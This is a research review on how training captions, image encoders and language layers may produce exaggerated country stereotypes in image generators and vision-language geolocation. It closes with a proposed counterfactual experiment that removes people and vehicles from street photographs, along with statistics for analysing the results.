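Changing the training data has side effects too. When OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the data for DALL-E 2, the filter discarded more pictures of women than of men, according to Rest of World, and the generator's gender bias worsened. OpenAI then reweighted the remaining images to restore the balance. Better captions might help, but annotators may label a blonde woman "American" and a Black man in traditional dress "Nigerian", which would put the stereotype back into the data.

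Another approach is to edit a finished picture. Mukherjee and colleagues built CultureAdapt, which finds objects tied to one country and redraws them for another. They counted an edit as successful if it moved the picture closer to the target country's name and further from the original country's name, as scored by CLIP. CultureAdapt succeeded in 54 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for an earlier method, and human judges had no clear preference between the two. The CLIP test may reward the associations that need correcting, because adding a sombrero is an easy way to bring a picture closer to the word "Mexico". Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the edited pictures may contain common stereotypes.

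Image generators may stereotype a country less if they were built there. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) includes Stable Diffusion pictures of Sudanese people wearing white robes and turbans to shop for groceries or take a flight. Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator, produced pictures of Indian men and women without such exotic details. These are examples rather than a measured comparison. A local generator might also stereotype other countries just as much, so an Indian model would need tests on many other nationalities. Alsudais (2025) found that traditional dress was common in one popular generator's pictures of people from 208 nationalities, even when it was impractical for the activity.

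Users can avoid the default American city with a more specific prompt, such as a street in Arizona. But they have to know what the default leaves out, and specific prompts work poorly for places that are rare in the model's training data. Some associations also persist when the prompt contradicts them. Rest of World describes research in which many of the people Stable Diffusion drew for "a poor white person" appeared to be Black.

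Holtermann and colleagues suggest reducing the influence of language through more multilingual training, guided by the SoS score, but they do not recommend removing it entirely. A Finnish building is a sensible answer to a request in Finnish for the president's house, but a request in Finnish for a medieval knight should not produce a Finnish forest.

Any attempt to increase variety also needs a target. Basu and colleagues measure variety with

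$$
D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}
$$

where *H* is the entropy of the answers to a question about the pictures and *K* is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. They considered whether generators should aim for well-kept, prosperous scenes, and chose the full range of conditions instead. Prosperous scenes can hide a lack of variety: FLUX.1-dev's pictures scored high for wealth and upkeep but low for visual diversity.

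However, a generator can produce maximum variety without being accurate. It would get a perfect score for wealth if its houses in every country were split evenly among five levels, from impoverished to luxurious. Few countries have housing like that, and the pictures would hide the real differences between countries. A target based on real frequencies would avoid both problems, but it requires the same counts of roads, buildings and people in ordinary photographs that researchers need to judge a geolocator's guesses.

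## From web captions to country features inside the model

Most multimodal models learn what countries look like from web images and their captions. An exaggerated link between a visual cue and a country could arise at several stages. The captions may cover few countries, or name a country mainly when the scene fits its reputation. The image encoder may store the link, and the language model may add its own when it writes the answer. The evidence is good for some of these steps but thin for others, and little of it concerns ordinary streets.

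### Which countries the captions name

*Where Do Images Come From?* examines three English-language collections, Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. The researchers chose 20 common subjects, including houses, roads, kitchens and flags, and sampled up to a million image-caption pairs per subject from each collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted any place name from a caption, a program looked up the closest matches in a database of place names, and Gemini then used these matches to choose a country. On 5,000 web captions that the researchers labelled by hand, this method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93, so about nine in ten of its answers were right and it missed few countries. An image whose caption includes the word "house" may show only the owner, so the researchers also trained a classifier to discard images that did not show the subject.

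The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48 percent of the captions that name a place. The three collections share 12 of their 15 most common countries, so replacing one with another would not change the mix of countries much.

| | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House captions that name no place | 37.1% | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| Road captions that name no place | 41.3% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
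| Located house captions from the top 15 countries | 89.8% | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| Located road captions from the top 15 countries | 77.6% | 81.7% | 70.8% |

In Re-LAION2B-en, the located captions for houses and roads come from these continents:

| | Europe | North America | Asia | Oceania | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 60.8% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Roads | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

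Only one in 200 of the houses that could be located is in South America. Europe's large share may partly reflect property advertising, since one sample caption offers a four-bedroom detached house in Rochester, England. For 47.5 percent of countries, the share of houses was less than two thirds of that expected from the number of households. For roads, measured against the length of each country's road network, the figure was 23.9 percent.

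The places mentioned in captions vary greatly with the language. South America accounts for 26.4 percent of places in Spanish captions, averaged over the subjects, but less than 2 percent in English ones. Asia accounts for 92.6 percent of places in Hindi captions. What a model learns from mostly English captions therefore reflects how English-speaking websites describe the world.

These figures are strong evidence about captions that name a place, but more than half of the captions in each collection don't name one, such as "nature, road, and forest image". The missing places probably don't follow the same distribution as the named ones, because people tend to leave out a location that they expect their readers to know. For example, a hypothetical collection might have 1,000 photographs of American streets and 100 of Ugandan streets. If captions named the place for 30 percent of the American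 photographs and 80 percent of the Ugandan ones, the profile would show 300 and 80, a ratio of less than four to one, although the real ratio is ten to one.

Captions without place names also affect what a model learns. If many photos of American streets have the caption "a quiet street", training links that scenery to the word "street" and not to the United States. This could help explain why image generators often draw something American when a prompt names no country.

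A geolocation model cannot reliably fill the gaps. On samples of these web images from nine countries, GeoCLIP predicted the correct country for 40 percent of house images and 55 percent of road images. Its mistakes would also add its own associations to the profile. For example, if it tended to place unpaved roads in India, the profile would show many unpaved roads from India.

### How varied each country's pictures are

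A country with few pictures could still appear in all its variety, and a common one could appear in the same few scenes again and again. To measure variety, the researchers used the Vendi score. They turned each image into a vector with CLIP and computed the similarity of every pair. With $\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities divided by the number of images, the score is

$$
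\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)
$$

The score can be read as the effective number of different images in a set. A hundred identical images score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common score 100.

In Re-LAION2B-en, the rank correlation between a country's number of images and their variety averaged 0.54 across the 20 subjects. It was 0.60 for roads but only 0.28 for houses. The calculation left out countries with 100 or fewer images of a subject, where variety may be lowest. The variety score also depends on CLIP. If CLIP distinguishes American houses more finely than Tanzanian ones, it will find more variety in the American ones.

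The number of images is a poor guide to the score. The collection has 715 pictures of roads from Norway and 274 from Mexico, but the score is 8.82 for Norway and 13.98 for Mexico. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads running through landscapes, while the Mexican ones also show people and cars. Captions for the Norwegian roads often mention mountains, scenery and bridges, and those for the Mexican roads mention the police and migrants.

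A model trained on these pairs could learn that an empty road is evidence for Norway and a crowded one evidence for Mexico. This is partly accurate because Norway is sparsely populated, but the pictures probably overstate the difference, since people photograph Norwegian roads for their views and Mexican roads for the news. The comparison is based on examples and word clouds, not a count of empty roads in each set.

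The same study also compared training images with images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.3, which was trained only on the English part of LAION, the source of Re-LAION2B-en. The model generated 250 images for each combination of subject and country, using prompts such as "photo of a car in India". The training images were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. The generated Indian cars looked old and dilapidated, although the training images of Indian cars varied widely.

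This weakens the explanation that models repeat stereotypes because their training pictures are stereotyped. In the Indian case, the narrowing seems to have happened after data collection. It could have happened during training or during image generation, when guidance strengthens whatever sets a prompt apart. The short prompts may also have contributed, since real captions usually contain more detail. The observation about cars comes from looking at examples, so it does not show how much older the generated cars were.

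### What captions mention and leave out

In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), van Miltenburg examined a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowd workers. The workers often added guesses, although the collection's creators had assumed that people who knew nothing about a photograph would describe only what they could see. Many workers described dark-skinned people as African-American wherever the photograph was taken, and described people who looked Asian as Chinese or Japanese.

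The workers also mentioned some people's ethnicity much more often than others'. Among the photographs whose descriptions contained the word "baby", van Miltenburg counted 504 with white babies, 66 with Asian babies and 36 with Black babies. A search for common ethnic labels found them in the descriptions of five of the white babies (about 1 percent), three of the Asian babies (5 percent) and four of the Black babies (11 percent). In some of the Asian cases, the label described the mother. The numbers are small, and the search would have missed a phrase such as "Chinese baby", but the results suggest that the workers treated white babies as the default.

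Van Miltenburg proposed that descriptions in several languages might make models rely less on what stands out to people from one country. This would help only where people's guesses about an image differ between languages. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found similar guesses in Dutch and German. For one photograph, workers writing in English, Dutch and German all suggested that a woman with a child was the grandmother.

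People who write web captions often know where the photograph was taken, because they took it or are selling the house it shows. Wrong guesses about the place should therefore be rarer than in Flickr30K. But the writers can still be selective about when they mention a place, and this can create a stereotype even if every caption is true.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 street photographs from each of two countries. Country A has a reputation for deserted streets and country B for lively ones, and people name the country in their captions more often when the street fits the country's reputation.

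| Street | Photographs | Captions that name the country | Share that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, in A | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Busy, in A | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Empty, in B | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Busy, in B | 800 | 240 | 30% |

Empty streets appear in 40 percent of the photographs from A and 20 percent of those from B, so the real likelihood ratio is 2. But among photographs whose captions name the country, 240 of 300 from A (80 percent) show empty streets, compared with only 20 of 260 from B (just under 8 percent). A model that learns countries from these captions will treat empty streets as about 10.4 times as common in A as in B.

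Selective naming can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose that people in B find empty streets unusual and name the country in 40 percent of captions for them, while all the other rates are 10 percent. Captions naming A then accompany 40 empty and 60 busy streets, and captions naming B accompany 80 of each. Empty streets make up 40 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, so the ratio falls to 0.8 and an empty street becomes weak evidence against A. The direction depends on whether people name a country when a scene is typical of it or when it is unusual there. The baby photographs can't show which is the case, because they concern ethnicity and the people who described them were not told the location.

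The table therefore shows how captions could exaggerate a cue, but it doesn't show that they do. Researchers could test this using photographs with coordinates. For a given country, they would compare the share of all such photographs that show empty streets with the share among those whose captions name the country. If the two shares match, selective naming cannot explain an exaggerated ratio.

One sample caption in *Where Do Images Come From?* reads "How Calabar-Odukpani Road Dualization Caused Five Accidents Within A Week". The profile counts it as a caption about Nigeria, although it doesn't name the country. To connect the picture with Nigeria, a model also has to learn from other text that Calabar is a Nigerian city. Large language models learn such facts, but a text encoder trained only on captions may learn fewer of them, especially for small towns.

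### A feature for Brazil

If training on captions creates links between scenery and countries, researchers should be able to find those links inside the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that individual units in an early version of CLIP responded to pictures and written words with related meanings. Some were region neurons, which respond to a particular part of the world. But one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may involve many neurons, so researchers have looked for better ways to separate the concepts.

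A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied it to CLIP and to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. For each patch of an image, the encoder produces a vector *x*. The autoencoder turns this into a much longer vector *f*(*x*), with 24,576 entries, and then tries to rebuild the original:

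$$
f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the vectors *b* to minimise

$$
\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)
$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Researchers look at the pictures that activate a feature most to see what it responds to.

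One of CLIP's features responds to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It does not respond to Machu Picchu in Peru or to the Argentine flag, so it is not a general feature for South America. Another feature responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. The items in each set look very different but are associated with the same country.

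Stevens and colleagues also looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2. The best candidate responded to the Brazilian pictures, but in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it responded most strongly to pictures of lamps. They found no comparable country features in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to CLIP's training with language.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, and CLIP's may simply have included more of Brazil. The researchers inspected the features by hand and report a few clear examples, without a score for every country. They also trained the autoencoders on ImageNet, whose pictures have labels for objects and animals. An autoencoder trained on photographs of streets around the world might separate out different features. DINOv2 could also spread information about Brazil across many features,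 none of which looks like a Brazil feature on its own.

A Brazil feature isn't necessarily a stereotype. The Brazilian flag is excellent evidence for Brazil, and so is Copacabana's pavement, which few other places have. The feature would be part of a stereotype if it also responded to crowded hillside housing in Colombia, or failed to respond to a tidy suburb of Curitiba. The published examples are mostly famous or festive, so we can't tell from them how the feature responds to an ordinary street.

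Sparse autoencoders let researchers test directly whether a feature affects the answer. A researcher changes one entry of *f*(*x*), rebuilds the vector, adds back the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and runs the rest of the model. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a feature for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, a classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a feature for sand in DINOv2, the labels for the sandy area changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while those for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

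They report no such intervention on the country features. One could suppress the Brazil feature in a picture of an ordinary street in Recife and see whether "a photo taken in Brazil" is still the highest-scoring caption. One could also raise the feature in a picture from Portugal and see whether that caption's score increases. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that CLIP contains a detector for Brazilian symbols, but not that its guesses about streets depend on that detector.

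### Separating captions from training images

In *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two encoders with the same architecture on the same ten million images. They used CLIP's method for one and the method of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, for the other. Only the CLIP-style encoder received the images' captions.

| Accuracy on | With captions | Without captions |
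|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Training with captions made no difference to an image encoder's overall performance on ImageNet, but it helped greatly with car models, which look alike and have different names. Liu and colleagues looked at pairs of images that the encoders trained with and without captions treated differently. The one trained with captions grouped images by the type of object or the text in them, while the other grouped them more by colour and style. They did not test countries, but these may resemble car models, since a street in Slovakia can look much like one in the Czech Republic while the captions use different names.

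In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent location. They passed photographs with known coordinates, balanced so that no area dominated, through various models. For each layer of each model, they fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the model's internal numbers. They report each probe's *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average coordinates.

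For landmarks and streets, *R*² reached 0.8 in the best models trained with text. Averaged over all image types, it was above 0.4 for the larger models trained with text and mostly below 0.3 for those trained on images alone. MetaCLIP, a CLIP-like model with 600 million parameters, beat a 7-billion-parameter DINO model trained on the same dataset without captions. This is the best evidence that captions themselves help an encoder learn about location.

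The models trained only on images still scored above zero. They may have learned to distinguish climates, since light and vegetation vary with latitude. But without captions, nothing connects this information about location to the name of a country.

Some of the advantage probably comes from reading. Models trained with captions located pictures of signs and text fairly easily, but the other models did not, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding about text. A high *R*² does not show whether a model is using strong evidence, such as a Portuguese shop sign, or what may be a stereotype, such as peeling paint. Blurring all writing in the street pictures and refitting the probes would show how much location information the scenery alone provides.

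These comparisons support the view that captions help models organise pictures by place. They provide little evidence about whether the resulting associations are exaggerated, because a perfectly calibrated geolocator would also have a high *R*².

### What happens when the model answers

*Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an image encoder's guesses with the answers of models that add a language model to it. Its benchmark, WikiTiLo, has 6,296 photographs from 30 countries, taken between 1826 and 2021. The researchers chose them by hand for visible clues such as architecture, clothing and writing.

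CLIP ViT-L/14 named the right country for 68 percent of the test pictures. OpenFlamingo and LLaMA-Adapter V2, two generative models built on the same encoder, reached at most 49 and 46 percent, so adding a language model seemed to make the answers worse. Twelve human volunteers averaged 48 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The module that connects the encoder to the language model may lose the relevant information, or the language model may receive it but not use it. They could not distinguish between these explanations because the connecting module in such models is closely tied to the language model.

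The form of the prompt also had a large effect. OpenFlamingo was right 4 percent of the time, about the level of chance, when it had to complete a sentence about the country, and 49 percent of the time when it answered a question that included a list of countries. LLaMA-Adapter did worse with such a list, at 23 percent instead of 46. The pictures and encoder were the same, so these models' trouble with instructions could account for much of their disadvantage.

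OpenFlamingo also named the right country 49 percent of the time, but picked the right one of eight world regions only 22 percent of the time. The region can be worked out from the country, so this failure concerns the language model rather than the picture. Turning the pictures grey hardly affected the generative models, and the researchers conclude that their answers do not really rest on visual cues. But with 30 countries, a model that ignored the picture would be right only about 3 percent of the time, so OpenFlamingo must have used something in the images, though perhaps nothing that depends on colour.

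Both models are old, and later systems follow instructions far better. The layer-by-layer probes are more recent. When Locatelli and colleagues gave the models a picture without a question, location became harder to predict in the later layers of Gemma 3, where *R*² sometimes fell below zero. LLaVA-1.5 showed a milder decline after the picture entered the language model. When the researchers asked the models to guess the latitude and longitude, Gemma's decline was much smaller, LLaVA's scores rose through the language layers, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.88 on landmarks.

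This suggests that the language model does more than pass on a fixed guess from the encoder. The question affects how much information about location survives, so the model may use the same picture differently when asked for a caption than when asked for a country. However, a fall in *R*² does not prove that information has disappeared, because a linear probe cannot detect information stored in a more complicated form.

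The rise after a question is also ambiguous. The probe reads the last position in the input, where the model prepares its answer, so it may be detecting the answer and not the visual evidence behind it. Pictures that the model assigns to the wrong country would help separate the two. If a picture is from Mozambique and the probe finds Mozambique in the early layers but India just before the answer, the language model has changed the encoder's correct prediction.

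A model's language layers could add such a bias from text alone, since the models Wongso and colleagues tested rated places differently without seeing any picture. Researchers could measure how much the language layers contribute by connecting the same frozen encoder to several language models and comparing their wrong answers. If the most common wrong country changed with the language model, the encoder could not be the only cause.

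Researchers can also intervene inside the language model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that a network originally trained only on text contained neurons that respond to the content of images. Changing these neurons' activity removed concepts from the network's captions. Researchers could use the same method to test whether suppressing the neurons for a country removes its name from captions of streets elsewhere that look like that country's streets.

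### Changing the training data

To show that an association in the training data caused the same association in a model, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, because finding the association in both does not prove causation. The controlled comparisons of CLIP and DINO vary whether the models train with captions, but not the mix of countries or what caption writers choose to mention, so they do not test how either of these affects stereotypes.

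A suitable experiment would start with street photographs that have coordinates and captions. One model would learn from the original captions, and another from captions with every place name removed. For a third model, a program would add the country to every caption, whether or not the writer had mentioned it. All three would see the same images in the same order.

In the invented collection, the third model should learn a likelihood ratio close to 2 for empty streets, because its captions name the country equally often for empty and busy streets. If it still behaved as though the ratio were 10, selective naming would not be the cause. The second model would show whether a Brazil feature can form from indirect clues, such as captions in Portuguese or the names of footballers. The experiment need not take much computing power. Liu and colleagues trained a model on ten million images in three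 days with four graphics processors, although a model of that size might not behave like a much larger one.

Rebalancing the training data is the most obvious remedy, but its effect depends on what one balances. Giving every country the same number of captions changes the base rates, which should help most with a model that writes "United States" whenever an image doesn't clearly indicate a country. It should help less when CLIP is used to choose among captions, because CLIP's scores already account for how common each caption is.

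Balancing by country does not correct an exaggerated cue. If each caption that names B counts twice, the 20 empty streets become 40 and the 240 busy ones become 480, so the share of empty streets stays just under 8 percent and the likelihood ratio remains 10.4. The same applies to the Mexican roads, since showing a model the same 274 pictures three times would add no new ones.

Correcting the ratio requires changing the weights within each country. In the example, each caption of an empty street in A would count half and each caption of a busy street three times, which restores the real 40 percent. In B, captions of empty streets would count 2.6 times and those of busy streets slightly less than once. This works for one cue whose real frequency is known. With many cues, the weights become unstable because some combinations, such as a quiet, well-kept street in a rarely photographed country,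 may appear in only a handful of pictures.

New photographs would solve that problem better than new weights, as long as people don't choose them in the same way as before. Existing photographs with coordinates are also a biased sample. Locatelli and colleagues found that their two sources, Flickr and Google Landmarks, were skewed towards major cities in Europe and North America, and had to limit how many pictures they used from each area. That evens out the number of pictures, but those from a small town may still show what a visitor thought worth photographing.

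## Testing whether an empty street changes the guess

Selective captions could teach a model to link empty streets with certain countries. Removing the people and vehicles from a picture of a street would show whether the model uses such a link. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the number of people or vehicles in street scenes and records which country a model names, although researchers have already tried most parts of such an experiment.

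Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*. They adapted CLIP to identify which of eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, such as Koreatown or Santa Monica, a Street View image came from. They then erased the vehicles, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels and checked how often the answer changed. For comparison, they erased random areas with the same number of pixels. In one adapted version of CLIP, erasing vehicles changed 1.91 percent of answers, or about 26 of 1,363, while erasing vegetation changed 7.92 percent.

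Cars seem to matter little here, but the result may not hold for guessing countries. Four in five test images were taken within 50 metres of a training image, so the model may have recognised particular buildings. The researchers left pedestrians in the images, and they counted every change of answer without checking whether the answers moved towards quieter districts.

### Choosing and editing the streets

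The street images should come from many countries and have known coordinates. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected a suitable kind of sample for *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, with 1,602 Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries, taken at random points and facing random directions. The experimenter would keep only busy scenes without readable signs, because a model could identify the country from a sign regardless of what else changed in the image.

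The experimenter also has to either name the suspected country, X, before seeing any results, or find X with half of the scenes and test it on the other half. Otherwise, with nearly 200 countries to choose from, the one whose count rises most will look striking even if emptiness has no effect.

An editing model then makes two versions of each photograph. In the emptied version, it removes every person and vehicle and fills in the road and pavement behind them. In the control version, it keeps the people and vehicles but removes other objects of about the same total size, such as bins, benches and shrubs. A crowded street may have too few of these objects to match that size, so the model may also have to redraw some patches of wall or pavement.

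The control is necessary because the editing process can change a model's answers regardless of what is removed. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a model judged statements about 500 photographs. Removing an object changed 9.4 percent of its answers, but 3.6 percent changed even when the researchers instructed the editor to preserve the picture. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, 13.8 percent changed after an object was removed and 8.0 percent changed after the control edit.

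Removing cars and people also removes other clues to the country, such as number plates, makes of car and the side of the road they drive on. The model might then name X only because the evidence for the true country is gone. Another version of the image could keep the street busy but replace the original cars and people with plain cars that have blank plates and distant figures in ordinary clothes. If the model names X more often for the emptied street than for this version, lost clues are unlikely to be the reason. The experimenter could also add the same plain cars and figures to streets that were empty when photographed. If emptiness prompts the guess, the model should then name X less often.

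Someone has to check the edited pictures before they are used in the analysis. *GeoCloak* (2026), a method for hiding a photograph's location by editing its clues, gives its editor examples of good and bad removals. The editor may remove a shop's name and reconstruct the surface around it, but not a large unrelated building or stretch of road. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, made small changes to street scenes, such as removing litter, and used a vision-language model to check that each picture still showed the same place and looked realistic. Of 250 proposed edits, 177 passed, but the pass rate was 80 percent for Amsterdam and 62 percent for Singapore, so rejecting edits can change the mix of countries. The analysis should therefore use only scenes for which every version passes.

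Strict checks can also remove the scenes that matter most. *Counterfactual Tests* discarded any picture in which more than 20 percent of the pixels changed. Applied to street scenes, this rule would exclude the most crowded streets, where removing everyone makes the greatest difference.

### Asking for the country and the description

The model sees each version in a separate conversation and answers "Which country is this?" many times. Repeating the question shows how often it guesses X, for example in 7 of 20 answers for one version and 3 of 20 for another.

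Small details of the procedure can change a model's answers. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate streets on qualities such as wealth and liveliness. Saving a picture with slightly different compression, which no viewer would notice, shifted the ratings by 43 percent of the average difference between two streets in the same city. Changing the order of the questions shifted them by 45 percent. The model was rating streets rather than guessing countries, but it would still be prudent to compress all versions of a picture in the same way, including the original, and to vary the order of any list of countries.

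In another conversation, the experimenter asks the model to describe the place and the people who live there. The emptied picture shows no residents, so the model has to describe them based on the surroundings or a guess about the country. Raters who don't know which picture is being described can count words such as "poor", "friendly", "dangerous" and "abandoned". The experimenter then repeats the question with the country stated in the prompt. If the descriptions of the emptied and control pictures now use the same words, the empty street probably affected the earlier descriptions by changing the model's guess about the country.

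### Counting the answers

In an invented example, a model gives one answer for each version of 200 busy streets, none of which is in X.

| Version | Answers naming X | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 15% |
| Control edit | 34 | 17% |
| Emptied | 50 | 25% |

Emptying the streets produces 20 more answers of X, but the control edits, which don't empty the streets, produce 4 more. Emptiness therefore accounts for 16 of the 20 extra answers, an increase of 8 percentage points.

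The uncertainty in this figure depends on how many individual scenes changed. Let *b* be the number of scenes for which the model names X only in the emptied version, *c* the number for which it names X only in the control version, and *n* the number of scenes. The difference and its standard error are

$$
d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}
$$

and an approximate 95 percent interval is *d* ± 1.96 × *SE*. If *b* is 22 and *c* is 6, the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.1 points. If *b* is 46 and *c* is 30, it runs from −0.5 to 16.5 points, so the effect could be zero. The model names X for 50 emptied and 34 control versions in both cases, which means that a study has to report the paired answers as well as the totals.

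When each picture has many answers, each scene contributes the difference between two shares, such as 7/20 − 3/20. The experimenter can then draw 200 scenes at random, allowing repeats, average their differences, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the averages forms the interval. Each draw must include all of a scene's answers, because a hundred answers about one street provide no information about other streets. Drawing whole cities is safer. Tan found that streets photographed during the same months shared part of their rating error, especially for greenery.

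### The same spot at busy and quiet hours

Real photographs of one spot at different hours avoid editing faults. Fixed cameras are especially useful because the view and lens stay the same. Ghodgaonkar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Worldwide Social Distancing through Large-Scale Computer Vision*, used 11,140 public cameras to count people and vehicles between April and August 2020, during and after the first COVID-19 lockdowns. In France, activity clearly increased after home confinement ended on 11 May. Researchers could show a model quiet and busy pictures from one such camera and ask it to name the country in each.

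An April picture and a July picture also differ in light and leaves. In Boston and Seattle, Tan's greenery ratings differed by 1.51 points out of ten between two visits when the trees had leaves during only one visit, and by 0.87 points when they had leaves during both or neither. Each pair of quiet and busy pictures therefore needs a control pair taken at the same spot in the same two seasons, with the same number of people and vehicles in both control pictures.

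Even without any construction, Tan's ratings of two photographs of the same street differed by two thirds of the average difference between streets. For liveliness, ratings differed more between photographs of the same street than between streets. Some of this may reflect how many people happened to be outside, but the study did not isolate that effect.

Lockdowns also emptied some cities much more than others. *Transportation Density Reduction Caused by City Lockdowns Across the World* (2021) used satellite images to count vehicles on main roads. Vehicle density fell by 76 percent in Wuhan, 29 percent in London and 18 percent in New York. On smaller roads, the researchers could not easily tell moving cars from parked ones, and a lockdown street full of parked cars isn't empty. Pictures from 2020 may also include masks or closed shutters, which a model could associate with news photographs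 from particular countries. Photographs taken at dawn on an ordinary Sunday would have fewer of these problems.

Street View's archive has dated pictures of the same places. Huang and colleagues used pictures from 2014, 2019 and 2024 to check whether models had memorised the images in their benchmark. But Martell, Terry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-source data pipeline for street-view images* that Google photographs streets infrequently and at inconsistent hours and seasons, so most streets may not have a suitable quiet and busy pair. If the guess shifted the same way in edited and real pairs, that would be strong evidence that the empty street caused the shift, because editing faults and seasonal changes are unlikely to have the same effect.

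### How large a shift is justified?

An 8-point shift towards X is not necessarily a stereotype, because X may really have more empty streets. Bayes' rule gives the justified size of the shift. Let $e_X$ be the share of comparable streets that are empty in X, and $e_O$ the share in the other countries the model considers plausible. Emptying a busy street takes away one cue and supplies the opposite one, so the odds of X should change by a factor of

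$$
m = \frac{e_X/(1-e_X)}{e_O/(1-e_O)}
$$

The table applies this factor to a model that, as in the example, gives X a 17 percent chance on the control edits. All the shares are invented.

| Empty streets in X | Empty streets elsewhere | Factor *m* | Justified chance of X | Justified shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 17.0% | 0 points |
| 30% | 25% | 1.29 | 20.8% | 3.8 points |
| 40% | 20% | 2.67 | 35.3% | 18.3 points |

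The model's shift from 17 to 25 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.6. That is more than the evidence in the first two rows supports, but less than the third row supports. The same answers could therefore indicate a stereotype or excessive caution, depending on how common empty streets are.

In the second row, 200 scenes would not be enough to show exaggeration, because the justified shift of 3.8 points lies within the narrower of the two intervals, 2.9 to 13.1 points. With 800 scenes and the same pattern of answers, that interval would be 5.5 to 10.5 points, which excludes 3.8. The shares of empty streets are also estimates, so the justified shift needs its own interval.

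The table also assumes that every scene starts at 17 percent. In practice, the calculation should use each scene's own starting probability of being in X. For factors above 1, this makes the average justified shift smaller than in the table, because probabilities near 0 or 100 percent change little.

The comparison needs the probability a model gives each country, not just its top answer. The top answer may change after a tiny shift in probability or stay the same after a large one. Researchers can read the probabilities directly from many open models. For other models, they can estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, provided the model samples its answers at random.

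### Who took the photographs, and when

Garrido-Valenzuela, Cats and van Cranenburgh counted people in millions of street-level images for *Where are the people?* (2023), so it should be feasible to estimate how often streets are empty in each country. The images could come from *Global Streetscapes* (Hou, Quintana and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 10 million images from 688 cities that volunteers uploaded to two public services.

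How much an empty street should change the guess depends on whether "empty" means without people or without cars. *Estimating city-level travel patterns using street imagery* (2018) examined 68,000 Street View images from 34 British cities and towns. About 10 percent (7,101) showed a pedestrian, and 72 percent (48,900) showed a car. Since about 90 percent of the British images have no pedestrian, such images can be at most about 1.12 times as common in any other country. A street without pedestrians is therefore almost no evidence against a British city, although a crowd might be. A street without cars could be stronger evidence, because only 28 percent of the British images had none.

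These shares also depend on the season and the neighbourhood. In the British sample, 43 percent of the images came from June to August and almost none from winter, and some cities' images came almost entirely from one season. Martell and colleagues drove the same route through Seattle 37 times between 2020 and 2023 and used a program to count the pedestrians in the images. After adjusting for other factors, they found 0.25 more people per image in summer than in autumn, and 1.38 fewer in the richest areas than in the poorest. If one country's pictures come mostly from wealthy suburbs and another's from poor city centres, the first will appear to have emptier streets even if the two countries are alike.

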